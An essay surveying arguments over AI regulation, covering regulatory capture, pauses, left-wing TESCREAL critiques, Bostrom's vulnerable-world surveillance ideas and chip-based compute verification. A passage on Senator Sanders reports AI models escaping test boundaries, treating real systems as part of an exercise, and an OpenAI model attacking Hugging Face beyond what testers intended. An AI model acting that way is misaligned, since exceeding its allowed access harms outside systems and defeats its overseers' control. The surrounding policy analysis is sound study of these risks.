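Tabarrok was too pessimistic when he wrote in 2024 that no government would seriously consider rules against AIs that pursue their own aims. A staff member at Britain's AI Safety Institute replied that people there were already working on this threat. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes how the White House began reviving government review of powerful models before release, although Sacks had earlier accused a "doomer industrial complex" of seeking regulatory capture. So even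 a hostile administration can change its mind, but it may not review models well.

### Kokotajlo's reply and the argument that followed

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that Tabarrok hadn't engaged with the case for rules meant to prevent extinction. He wrote that Yudkowsky and others who want such rules know that regulation often fails to work as intended, but want to try anyway because they think worlds that don't regulate AGI are "even more doomed". He asked what Tabarrok thought would happen without any regulation.

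It's a fair question, since Tabarrok spends most of his post on how governments fail and much less on how companies would do without them. Kokotajlo made a comparison to surgery, which he said often goes badly, though people still operate on a patient who would otherwise probably die. But they operate because they have some evidence that the operation helps, and there is much less evidence that AI laws would help.

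Ngo, who had complained that people ignored regulatory capture, thought the strictest rules might cause a catastrophe. Such rules might lead to totalitarianism, or governments might be worse than companies at making AI safe. He therefore doubted that people who put the risk of extinction at 10% were still natural allies of people who put it above 80%.

Two people could agree completely about how governments behave and still disagree about a strict AI law because they start with different estimates of extinction risk. Suppose, for illustration, that the law removes a quarter of the extinction risk but adds a 5% risk of permanent tyranny, and that both people consider the two outcomes equally bad. For someone who puts the extinction risk at 80%, the law removes 20 points of risk and adds 5, so it is worth passing. For someone who puts it at 10%, the law removes only 2.5 points and adds 5, so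 it makes things worse.

Kokotajlo said he had raised the danger of capture with Ngo many times and had called it the most likely outcome. He didn't want more AI regulation in general. As a minimum, he wanted companies to tell the public what their internal systems could do, so that nobody could run a secret AGI project. He also wanted them to publish what goals and limits their AIs were supposed to have, and why anyone should believe those claims. At the other extreme, he suggested that all AGI research take place in one United Nations project, whose members would vote on each major training run.

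The reporting rule gives officials little discretion, because outsiders can read and judge the reports. This avoids many of Tabarrok's objections, though somebody still has to punish companies that lie. The UN project is much more exposed to his objections, because its members would be governments with armies, voting on a technology that each of them wants.

Another commenter asked why anyone would trust companies with the risk of extinction if they care only about the next quarter's profit. Tabarrok replied that markets give owners a reason to plan ahead. A farmer about to retire won't exhaust his soil, because that would lower the price of the farm, whereas a politician about to leave office has no such asset to sell. This argument works for soil because the farm's price reflects the damage. But an AI company is judgment-proof, so its share price can't reflect the full harm of an extinction,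 however patient its investors are.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, the commenter tlevin, who mentioned a libertarian past, argued that Tabarrok had shown only that governments will regulate AI badly "by default", not that asking for a particular rule does harm. Tabarrok answered that good rules can turn bad later. His example was the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which environmentalists won in the 1970s and which makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of projects before approving them. He said the law now hinders clean energy because oil and gas have exemptions that solar and wind farms lack.

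In response, tlevin listed laws that had worked, such as the Clean Air Act and the bans on leaded petrol and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Tabarrok would have to show that an AI law is more likely to turn out like NEPA than like these. He would also have to consider who else is lobbying. If Congress is going to pass something about AI anyway, people who worry about extinction won't keep the industry unregulated by declining to lobby, and will only leave the drafting to others.

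### How a safety law could make AI less safe

Tabarrok says more about why governments fail than about what then happens inside an AI company. The pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn covered the effects inside companies in 2023 in *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, using very short stories about an invented regulator. The one about a hit film ends with AI research moving abroad. 1a3orn doesn't expect any of the stories to happen exactly as written, but expects more than one of the patterns to appear if heavy regulation passes.

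In one story, a safety researcher named Alice has spent two months looking for dangerous abilities in her company's new model and worries that she hasn't explored it fully. The model is also slightly worse than the last one at recognising people with facial tattoos or partly shaved heads. She and her manager both think this problem is minor, but the regulator won't approve the model until she fixes it. The rules are older than the technique that worries her, so they don't mention it. Her manager tells her to work only on getting approval or lose her job.

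Scientists who study human subjects already face something like this, because they need permission from an ethics board. A researcher quoted in *We can prevent progress* guessed that the board's requirements and related problems may have accounted for more than half the effort of one project. But the company might soon have ended Alice's search even without a regulator, because it has found nothing dangerous so far and her manager's boss is losing patience.

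In another story, a small team wants computing power for a harmless experiment on how AI models work inside. The regulator refuses, while approving huge requests from big AI labs and military contractors. Those companies have known the officials for years, and the forms suit their kind of request. When one team member protests that the agency exists to prevent extinction, his colleague replies that he is assuming it will pursue a goal because people built it for that goal, a mistake he would never make about an AI.

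This should worry rationalists in particular. They argue that AI is risky because training a system to do what you want doesn't guarantee that it will end up with the goals you intended, and a coalition of politicians has much cruder control over an agency than engineers have over a model.

In a third story, Congress wants fewer dangerous developers, so it requires a licence for any model above a compute threshold. The useful open-weight models disappear, and everyone has to buy from a few large companies. Their profits double, and they put the money into more AI. Before long, three of them make more than half of everything manufactured in the United States, and Congress can no longer control them.

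The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, uses economist Bruce Yandle's "Bootlegger and Baptist" theory to explain how such a law might pass. Baptists support a ban on Sunday alcohol sales because they think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers support it because they sell more when the shops are shut. In R Street's version, the people worried about AI are the Baptists, most of them sincere, and the big AI companies are the bootleggers. Those companies have good reason to want protection from competition. Five or six of them have held the lead at different times, about ten more are close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by roughly 80% since 2023.

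R Street would rather have insurers and private standards bodies compete to certify AI systems, because a certifier that approved bad models would lose customers. It cites credit-rating agencies as an example. But before the 2008 financial crisis, those agencies gave top ratings to bundles of mortgages that later failed, and the banks selling the bundles paid for the ratings. Andreessen treats the response to the same crisis as a failure of regulation. On the website of his firm, a16z, he argues that Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 to rein in the big banks, that the banks took it over, and that they are now much larger.

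The theory fits AI only partly. If large companies expected safety laws to protect them, OpenAI, Google and Meta should have welcomed SB 1047, but all three opposed it. They may have thought that this particular bill would hurt them more than it protected them.

### Inconsistent, mistaken or self-defeating

Critics of the AI exception often conflate the charges that it is inconsistent, that it is consistent but mistaken about AI, and that acting on it will backfire.

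In *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI*, Soares raised the charge of inconsistency against himself, asking whether he wanted markets that are "free except when I'm personally uncomfortable about the solution". He thought not. The free-market critics mostly don't make this charge. Tabarrok is suspicious of the state on many issues (another of his posts is titled "Surgery Works Well Without The FDA"), but he writes that one can think governments are imperfect and still support AI regulation, since the point of campaigning is to change what decision-makers do. Landau-Taylor thinks Yudkowsky's plan is bad but calls the argument for it "locally valid", meaning that its conclusion follows from its premises.

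Some critics of regulation are open to a similar charge. In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, Salib (2025) is sceptical of AI regulation in general. But he is puzzled by writers who say that AI could soon kill millions and that narrow rules are necessary, yet oppose the narrow rules that legislators propose.

The second charge is that there isn't enough danger to justify regulation. In *Rules for Robots*, a paper for the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, Broughel criticizes "Ready! Fire! Aim!" rules, which officials write before they know whether a problem exists. He thinks extinction risk deserves careful study, and should take priority if someone shows that the danger is large enough. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett finds it hard to name a technology that society clearly under-regulates today, so he expects further campaigning to push AI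 rules past the right level. Yudkowsky could cite gain-of-function research as a counterexample.

In the summer of 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders called for an AI pause after models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had got out of control during tests. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute replied in *Senator Sanders' Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues* (2026) that Anthropic's and Meta's models had internet access only because of human error, and that they treated real systems as part of the exercise. He takes the OpenAI model's attack on Hugging Face more seriously, because the model went further than its testers intended. But he thinks the attack taught defenders about weaknesses they hadn't known of, and that a pause would let attackers catch up with defenders.

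Londoño is probably right that these models weren't hostile, but human error isn't very reassuring. If companies can't reliably keep a test off the internet, they may make the same mistake with a model that is much harder to stop.

Tabarrok, 1a3orn and R Street mainly support the third charge, that regulation will backfire. Landau-Taylor does too, but he also thinks the exception is mistaken because he sees no reason to expect superintelligence soon. That view of superintelligence was easier to believe in January 2025 than it is now. The charge that regulation will backfire should trouble Yudkowsky most, because someone who thinks extinction is very likely can tolerate a law that wastes billions, but not one that makes extinction more likely.

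### Whether a blunt halt needs less skill

One reply is to give officials an easier job. Kokotajlo preferred other proposals to a pause but saw its appeal, because a simple rule is harder to capture than a complicated one. An agency enforcing a halt mainly has to detect whether anyone is training a very large model, whereas a licensing agency has to decide whether each model is safe, which nobody knows how to do.

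The laws that Tabarrok and tlevin cited give this some support. The ban on leaded petrol is an outright prohibition on something inspectors can test for. NEPA sets up a procedure, and each step gives somebody a chance to object or ask for special treatment. A halt would also apply to few companies at first, perhaps under twenty, and each would have a strong reason to report a rival that cheated.

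There is good reason not to demand much skill from regulators at the moment. Axios cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the federal body that tests AI models has $15 million a year and needs $84 million to do its work under President Trump's own plan. Winter and Bullock would avoid heavy regulation in the short term while building up the government's ability to regulate well. That is sensible if there are years to spare, but someone who expects superintelligence in 2028 may think officials only have time to learn to administer a blunt rule.

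However, public choice theory predicts that a halt will be hard to pass and to keep. A halt imposes enormous costs on a few rich companies and spreads its benefits over everybody, and economists say lobbyists usually defeat laws like that. Kokotajlo himself expected the companies to be too powerful for a pause to happen.

A halt would also become more complicated over time. A hospital would ask to train a model that designs drugs, and Yudkowsky himself considered allowing roughly that in his Time essay. An official would then have to decide whether the model was also learning to plan. Officials would also have to keep lowering the limit on computing power, and Landau-Taylor expects them to demand more surveillance each time. The company that was ahead when the halt began would stay ahead, which gives at least one bootlegger a reason to support the halt. A blunt rule takes less skill to start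 than a licensing system, but after ten years it might take nearly as much to run.

### Whether it helps that bad regulation is slow

Libertarians complain that regulation slows industries down, but many supporters of AI regulation want AI to slow down. One commenter on the 2023 post *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world* thought that even a vague idea that rules were coming might scare off investors, and counted that as a benefit.

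But a clumsy law can also slow down the work that makes AI safe. Suppose that AI will become dangerous in 8 years at its present pace, while researchers need 10 years to learn how to control it. A law that cuts the pace of AI progress by a third postpones the danger to

8 / (2/3) = 12 years

If Alice and her colleagues lose a tenth of their working time to compliance, they need 10 / 0.9, or about 11 years, and finish in time. If they lose a quarter, they need more than 13 years and finish too late. The most they can lose and still finish in time is a sixth. So a law can be quite wasteful and still help, as long as it slows AI much more than it slows safety research.

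The same post also predicts that companies will pass off a dangerous new model as a small improvement on an approved one to avoid a new certification. Boeing similarly played down the changes to its 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people. AI companies could do this more easily than Boeing, because two versions of a model may differ only in numbers that nobody can interpret.

Landau-Taylor doubts that even a successful delay would help. He thinks American institutions are getting worse, and that an Eisenhower administration would therefore have handled AI better than Obama's, and Obama's better than Biden's. If that continues, a ten-year delay would leave the hardest decisions to a less competent government. He would rather people spent their careers improving universities, companies and the civil service.

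Landau-Taylor's argument is about institutions, but many people who want a delay want it for research, and scientists don't usually forget what they have learned when a government gets worse. A commenter on *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, a forum discussion of his essay, added that AI will probably do some smaller damage before it can wipe anyone out, and that slower development leaves more time to react. His point is stronger against Yudkowsky, who has little hope for the research and wants to wait for more intelligent humans. Landau-Taylor thinks that could take a century or more, and few governments stay competent for that long.

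A short delay at the right moment might achieve much of what a long one would. Kokotajlo guessed that a one-year pause around the arrival of AGI would provide roughly half the benefit of a ten-year pause and cut the risk by at least ten percentage points. Barnett doubted this, partly because he estimated the total risk at not much more than 10%. He thought a one-year pause might still be worth the lives lost because of it, but he wasn't convinced by people's explanations of how it would make AI safer.

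### Arms control and states that exempt themselves

Supporters of a halt can also point out that governments have kept some dangerous weapons under control. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be fifteen or twenty nuclear powers by 1975. More than sixty years later there are nine. Officials didn't have to be especially wise or unselfish to achieve this. Countries that already had the bomb didn't want their neighbours to get it, so self-interest gave them a reason to support the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

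But the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows five countries to keep their nuclear weapons, and four other countries have them outside the treaty. That has been tolerable because a country can own a bomb for decades without using it. If a superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who built it, a treaty that exempted even one country's army would fail. The ban on biological weapons is closer to what Yudkowsky wants, because it exempts no country. But the Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then secretly ran the largest germ-warfare programme in history.

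Governments may have financial as well as military reasons to exempt themselves. The Cato Institute (2026) warned that both Trump and Sanders favoured public ownership stakes that could turn AI policy into "a vehicle for state control". A government that owned part of an AI company would also lose money by shutting it down.

Legislatures sometimes restrict their own government. Tabarrok himself says that NEPA regulates the federal government more strictly than anyone else and often obstructs it. One commenter told Ngo that if he feared governments would be bad at making AI safe, he should want a law forbidding them to build it. But opponents of a highway can sue under NEPA because they can see the plans, and nobody can sue over a military datacentre they don't know exists.

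Much therefore depends on what officials come to believe. A general who thinks a superintelligence would kill his own side too has no more reason to build one than to release a plague without a vaccine, but he will want to have it first if he hears only that it would be immensely powerful. Landau-Taylor thinks the AI companies' founders heard only about the power, and he expects governments to do the same.

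## The objection from the left

Critics on the left mostly think the AI exception is too narrow. Someone who is libertarian about everything except superintelligence would still leave much to the market, including software that screens out job applicants by race and companies that pay people very little to label disturbing material for training data. The critics think people who distrust the state have focused on the one AI danger that hasn't happened yet and neglected discrimination, labour, monopoly and corporate power.

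This complaint mixes claims about where the ideas came from, who pays for them, which harms they leave out and whether the danger is real. Some of these claims have much better evidence than others.

### Where the ideas came from

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies algorithmic bias, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, published the best-known scholarly version of this objection in 2024. They use the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect AI to improve itself until it far exceeds people, cosmists want our descendants to settle space and re-engineer it, and longtermists think effects on the far future should weigh heavily in decisions now. Torres explained in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* that the acronym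 began as a way to shorten the paper, because people such as Bostrom had ties to so many of these movements that listing them each time was unmanageable.

Jaiswal (2025) summarises the argument in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. Gebru and Torres trace the movements through transhumanism to the early twentieth-century eugenicists, who wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. They think the eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes survive, for instance in a preoccupation with IQ. They also argue that these ideologies drive the race to build AGI. On *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page run by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they write that the movement to build AGI uses the language of safety "to evade accountability".

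The claim about the race has good support. Torres told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that Google bought DeepMind to make money, but that its founders had started it because of ideas about superintelligence they met in these circles. Landau-Taylor, who has very different politics, also thinks AI-risk activists inspired the founders of the AI companies. Torres's further claim that without these ideologies we almost certainly wouldn't be talking about AGI is harder to believe. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener warning about "the dominance of the machine" in 1960, decades before the extropians. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* points out that many of the basic techniques came from universities.

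The acronym is less useful for explaining what anyone wants governments to do. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan agrees that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share some unusual assumptions, such as that the future will get very strange very soon. She compares this to Republicans and Democrats both assuming that voters should choose their leaders. But Yudkowsky wants to halt AI, while Andreessen thinks people who delay it are responsible for deaths. Brennan also objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all. Some left-wing writers dislike the label too. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, who discussed it on Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times* (2025), have argued that each of these philosophies has a progressive wing that Gebru and Torres ignore.

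Torres also describes a "more libertarian strain" of transhumanism and effective altruism that influenced the AGI race. The word "libertarian" fits More and Thiel well but not most effective altruists, since nearly ten times as many of them lean left as call themselves libertarian. If effective altruists have neglected workers and discrimination, libertarianism probably isn't the main reason.

### Who pays for the work

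Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe how a small community came to influence what companies, universities and governments think about AI. They studied its online forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. A computer science student might join a club, read Bostrom, get career advice from the community, take a job at an AI company and read safety papers on the community's forum in the evenings. Everyone the student relies on for facts would also share the student's moral outlook.

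Money helped this community grow. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire later convicted of fraud, funded many of its projects through his FTX Future Fund. Ahmed told Hendrix that some computer science professors took grants to get out of a semester's teaching without asking about the ideas behind the money. Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the journal issue in which both 2024 papers appeared, said that EA and longtermist nonprofits spend $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the German group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp give the example of a fellow whom an Open Philanthropy programme placed with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of the four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy.

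According to Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) made about $840 million in grants in 2025. Nearly $490 million, or 58%, went to long-term and existential risks, mostly AI safety, and about $150 million, or 18%, to global health and development. So EA's largest funder does now put extinction well ahead of poverty. This doesn't show that the money came at the expense of research on discrimination or labour, which the same donors might never have funded.

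Critics also see a conflict of interest. Torres (2026) predicted in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* that Anthropic's stock market listing would bring EA billions of dollars. Williams (2026) made a similar charge in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, but worried that the movement is too open to handing the future to AI.

A donor whose fortune is in Anthropic shares has a financial reason to prefer technical research to a ban. That might help explain why so much money goes to research that, as Jacobin complains, often makes models more capable without making them safe. But it doesn't explain MIRI's position well, because the international halt MIRI wants would probably destroy much of the value of those shares. The conflict of interest is therefore a better reason to suspect people who ask for too little regulation of AI companies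 than people who want to shut those companies down.

### Which harms the exception leaves out

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call one common complaint the "distraction argument". The argument is that talent, money and attention are limited, so effort spent on preventing extinction leaves less for people whom AI already harms, and they must wait for justice until somebody has dealt with a speculative danger.

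Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the objection's claim about public opinion. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read five headlines about AI catastrophes. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The catastrophe headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, but didn't consistently make them less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe did rate the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That effect narrowly missed significance after a correction for the number of tests, and it disappeared in the larger third experiment.

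The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't crowd out other worries. But the experiments don't measure what legislators or donors do, and a Senate committee can't hold two hearings at once as easily as a voter can worry about two things.

Roytburg and Miller found 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and sorted them by keywords. About 2,960 were purely about ethics, 2,870 purely about safety and 610 mixed. Ethics and safety researchers seldom worked together, and 83% of the collaborations Roytburg and Miller counted stayed within one group. But ethics papers were slightly more common than safety papers, so research on present harms has hardly vanished. A count of papers can't settle whether there would have been even more of it without the interest in extinction.

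The critics are right that the AI exception is narrow, and its supporters intended it to be. The two sides disagree about whether markets, courts and public complaint deal well enough with everything else.

Some harms from today's AI are harder to notice than an invented court case. An applicant rejected by a hiring program usually gets a polite email with no explanation. The applicant can't compare it with the emails other people got, so may never learn that there were grounds to sue, and the employer may not know either. Hidden discrimination can therefore escape correction for the same reason as a hidden fault in a dangerous model, though it does far less damage and people can still fix it once they find it. A libertarian who accepts the argument from invisible errors has some reason to support at least a duty to audit hiring programs and publish the results.

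Data centres raise an even more ordinary problem. A data centre that drains a town's water supply harms its neighbours without their consent, much as lead dust harms the child who breathes it in Soares's example. A consistent libertarian should want the company to pay for the harm.

The left has a harder time persuading libertarians about monopoly and labour. A libertarian can say that an underpaid data worker accepted the job, and that regulation often creates the monopolies that people then ask regulators to break up. These are old disagreements about markets, and AI changes them only if a few companies become so powerful that workers and customers have no real alternatives.

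Müller and Spielkamp offer a reason to care about present harms that doesn't depend on being left-wing. If companies and governments use AI to violate people's rights, democracy may decay, and countries that can't govern themselves will be worse at cooperating against a larger danger. They think longtermists neglect this path to disaster because it is harder to model than an AI escaping control. They admit that this bias needs more empirical research, but the path is plausible. Anyone who wants an international treaty on AI also depends on governments that can keep one.

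Many people who worry about extinction do support broader rules, or at least work with people who do. Roytburg and Miller note that the 2023 call for a moratorium had broad support from both camps. SB 1047 had a progressive co-sponsor, and the Future of Life Institute's liability bill covers disasters far smaller than extinction. But these examples have little to do with discrimination or wages. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) observe that it would be natural to define AI safety as reducing any harm from AI, but that the field's researchers often don't talk about it that way.

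Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that is close to Yudkowsky's. They say that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, because nobody can list what it should and shouldn't do. They want companies to build AI for well-defined tasks. Jenna Burrell, the other editor of the journal issue, gave Hendrix the example of a system that only diagnoses disease. Yudkowsky drew a similar line when he suggested a possible exception for AIs trained only on biology. Like Gebru and Torres, he would treat a general-purpose model as more dangerous than a specialised one, although they have today's products in mind and he is thinking of superintelligence.

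### Who should write the rules

*Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI* (Greenwood 2026) compares AI regulation with drone regulation. Regulators handled drones through a slow, boring process in which aviation experts studied how to keep them from hitting jet engines and people. Greenwood imagines that the funding had gone instead to young bloggers who feared that superintelligent dogs would grow thumbs and fly drones at humanity. These bloggers live in the same group houses as the drone companies' employees and dismiss questions about real crashes as trivial. Greenwood thinks America is treating AI almost exactly this way, while the public worries about jobs, data centres, scams and violence that chatbots encourage.

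The joke works only if superintelligence is about as likely as dogs with thumbs. Several companies are openly trying to build superintelligence, while none is spending billions of dollars to breed such dogs. Aviation regulators also learn a lot from crashes, but no one could learn from an accident that killed everyone.

But Greenwood has a good point about who should be in charge. Experienced safety regulators know how to investigate accidents and how to refuse a company that insists its product is safe, and very few AI researchers have done either. Regulators who socialize with the people they regulate are also easier to capture, as public choice economists would agree. A government could hire ordinary safety officials to handle ordinary harms and still ask AI researchers what a superintelligence might do.

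Karpf (2026) is mostly wrong to claim, in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, that rationalists think they are cleverer than everyone else and therefore want the industry to regulate itself, or at best want its leaders to agree on rules for governments to adopt. This description fits some company executives, and perhaps people who put their hopes in voluntary pauses, but not Yudkowsky, who wants governments to take the chips away, or Alexander, who backed SB 1047.

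Karpf, who writes about technology and politics, would have wanted strong federal rules under a President Harris, but he calls the Trump administration "an authoritarian clown show" and asks which of its members anyone would put in charge of AI. He would rather slow the industry by fighting data centres and waiting for the financial bubble to burst, so that a later government has time to rebuild its expertise. Tabarrok also insists on judging a law by the officials who would run it, but his objection applies to nearly everyone who might hold office.

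### Whether the origins affect the truth of the risk

An argument can be sound even if the first person to make it was a libertarian, a eugenicist or a member of a strange social scene. Whether a superintelligence would escape human control doesn't depend on what More read or how respectable Yudkowsky's friends are. People also use the argument from origins for opposite purposes. Gebru and Torres say that talk of extinction helps AI companies avoid accountability. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Trump administration attacks effective altruists for spreading "doom".

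An argument's origins matter more when the public can't check it and has to trust the people making it. After Coxon resigned, many commentators reasoned that if people inside the AI companies were frightened, everyone else should be too. Karpf accepts that the insiders are sincere but denies that this makes them right. He says practically the whole AI safety community belongs to the rationalist community, whose members have talked one another into the same extreme beliefs. Duncan adds that friendships, romances and funding tie together many of the organisations that now ask for the public's trust.

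Ten worried experts can be much stronger evidence of danger if they reached their views independently. Suppose an expert is twice as likely to be worried if the danger is real as if it isn't, and you initially put the chance that it is real at 1%. If ten experts become worried independently, the odds rise by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the chance rises to about 91%. If nine of them copied the tenth, the odds only double, and the chance is about 2%.

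The true number of independent opinions is somewhere in between. Karpf exaggerates, because Hinton and Bengio made their names in academic AI research and became worried late. Hoes and Gilardi also cite a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% probability to outcomes such as human extinction. Grace, who led the survey, belongs to the rationalist community, but the respondents were researchers in the wider field. Müller and Spielkamp object that such figures are only opinions about something that has never happened, and that asking more people doesn't make them measurements. That is a fair reason to distrust the exact number, but it doesn't justify treating the probability as zero.

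Müller and Spielkamp also argue that longtermists set their priorities by multiplying a small probability by a nearly infinite number of future people, which produces a figure that outweighs the rights of anyone alive today. Some philosophers do reason like this. But a 1% chance of killing everyone alive today amounts to 80 million expected deaths, without counting anyone unborn. Brennan therefore thinks the disagreement is mainly about facts. Someone who expects AI to threaten humanity within 30 years will worry about it, and someone who doesn't will worry more about climate change, whatever they think about future generations.

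A critic can challenge those facts directly. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025), in *AI going rogue?*, examine the unstated assumptions behind existential risk and recommend paying less attention to the worst imaginable outcome and more to how people and institutions use AI. If those assumptions are wrong, the case for the AI exception fails regardless of who first made it or paid for it.

Someone who doubts the rationalists' motives still has to decide what to do about AI. Brennan points out that Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Brennan can't see how anyone would enforce it without threatening some kind of military force.

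## How much monitoring AI restrictions would need

How much monitoring a government would need to restrict AI depends mostly on who could build a dangerous system. If building one takes a company with a giant datacentre, inspectors can visit the datacentre, but if a student could do it on a laptop, someone would have to monitor every laptop.

### Bostrom's urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white (helpful) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He imagines that physicists in the 1930s had discovered how to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people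 in a world of 8 billion, would then destroy a city whatever the punishment.

He hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless humanity leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would wreck civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

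He describes four ways a world could be vulnerable. With "easy nukes", a single person or small group can cause mass destruction. With a "safe first strike", a few powerful actors have strong reasons to use a destructive technology, as two nuclear powers would if whichever fired first came through unharmed. In "worse global warming", millions of people each do a little damage that adds up to a catastrophe. In "surprising strangelets", a physics experiment destroys the planet because the people in charge misjudged the risk.

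For a world where nuclear weapons are easy to make, Bostrom sketches a "high-tech panopticon", named after a prison design in which a guard can see every inmate. Everyone would wear a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send everything they record to AI programs. If the programs detected something suspicious, a "freedom officer" would watch the video and could send a drone or the police. Bostrom estimates that monitoring everyone in the world would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world economic output.

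He doesn't recommend building it. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He argues that the hypothesis gives people a reason to want stronger policing and global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He doesn't say whether it outweighs the other reasons. He also lists dangers, such as despots becoming safe from rebellion, or a world government being taken over by a bad ideology and never allowing an alternative.

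Libertarians still had good reason to be alarmed. Bostrom points out that a new black ball might give only hours or days of warning, while a surveillance system would take years to build, so governments might have to build it beforehand and leave it on standby. He admits that this means "turnkey totalitarianism", but says the risk might be worth accepting. Anyone who thinks that agencies rarely give up a power will expect someone to switch the system on.

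Some critics read more into Bostrom's text than it supports. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* treats the panopticon as Bostrom's plan, though its author conceded to a reader that the wording had been "a little sloppy". *AI doomers will doom us* groups Bostrom with Yudkowsky and warns that enforcing their moratorium on AI would require a "police state panopticon".

In a note, however, Bostrom compares the race to build superintelligence to the safe first strike rather than to easy nukes, because a leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe AI and losing to somebody more reckless. He doubts that monitoring citizens would do much about this kind of danger, and thinks it might even make conflict between states worse. Addressing the danger requires an agreement that binds the few actors involved. The panopticon becomes relevant to AI only if ordinary people can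 build dangerous AI.

### Watching chips instead of people

For now, training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI's governance researchers, describes how few companies make them. Nvidia designs the vast majority, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them. China is building its own supply chain, but nobody could easily copy the existing one in secret.

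The datacentres are also conspicuous. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 chips is hard to hide and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about a site with 1,000, and think one with fewer than 100 would be quite difficult to find.

Finding a datacentre doesn't reveal what its chips are doing. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a way for inspectors to find out without seeing a company's secrets. (Chinchilla was a language model.)

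Fewer than two dozen plants in the world can make suitable chips, so under the scheme governments would record each chip as it left the factory and keep a directory of owners. Built-in software would pause the chip at random moments and copy the part of the AI model then in its memory. The company that owns the chip would store the copy, and inspectors could later read a short fingerprint of it from the chip. Because the company couldn't predict when the copy would be made, it couldn't swap in harmless numbers just beforehand.

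The company must also keep a record of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors pick chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the fingerprints. The company must then produce the training record that explains each fingerprint. To test the record, both sides use a group of computers that they both trust and that has no outside connection. These computers repeat a few short stretches of the training and check that the results nearly match. They can then work out whether the run broke the rules, and report only the answer. A company that refuses to cooperate with these checks looks guilty.

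Inspectors wouldn't have to check every chip. Suppose an illegal run used 1% of a company's chips, and each of those chips holds a fingerprint from it. The chance that *s* random inspections all miss is

0.99ˢ

which falls below 10% after 230 inspections. Shavit did a fuller calculation for a world with 10 million chips, each about three times as fast as an H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time. To have a 90% chance of catching a run of 10²⁵ operations within a month of its end, inspectors would need to check about 232,000 chips a year. At 1,000 chips each, that is 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021.

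Random checks need more inspectors as the limit falls, because a smaller run uses fewer chips and is harder to find. On the same assumptions, a limit of 10²⁴ operations would take about 2,300 inspectors. A limit of 10²² would take about 230,000, who would check every chip about 23 times a year, so random checks are affordable only when the limit is high.

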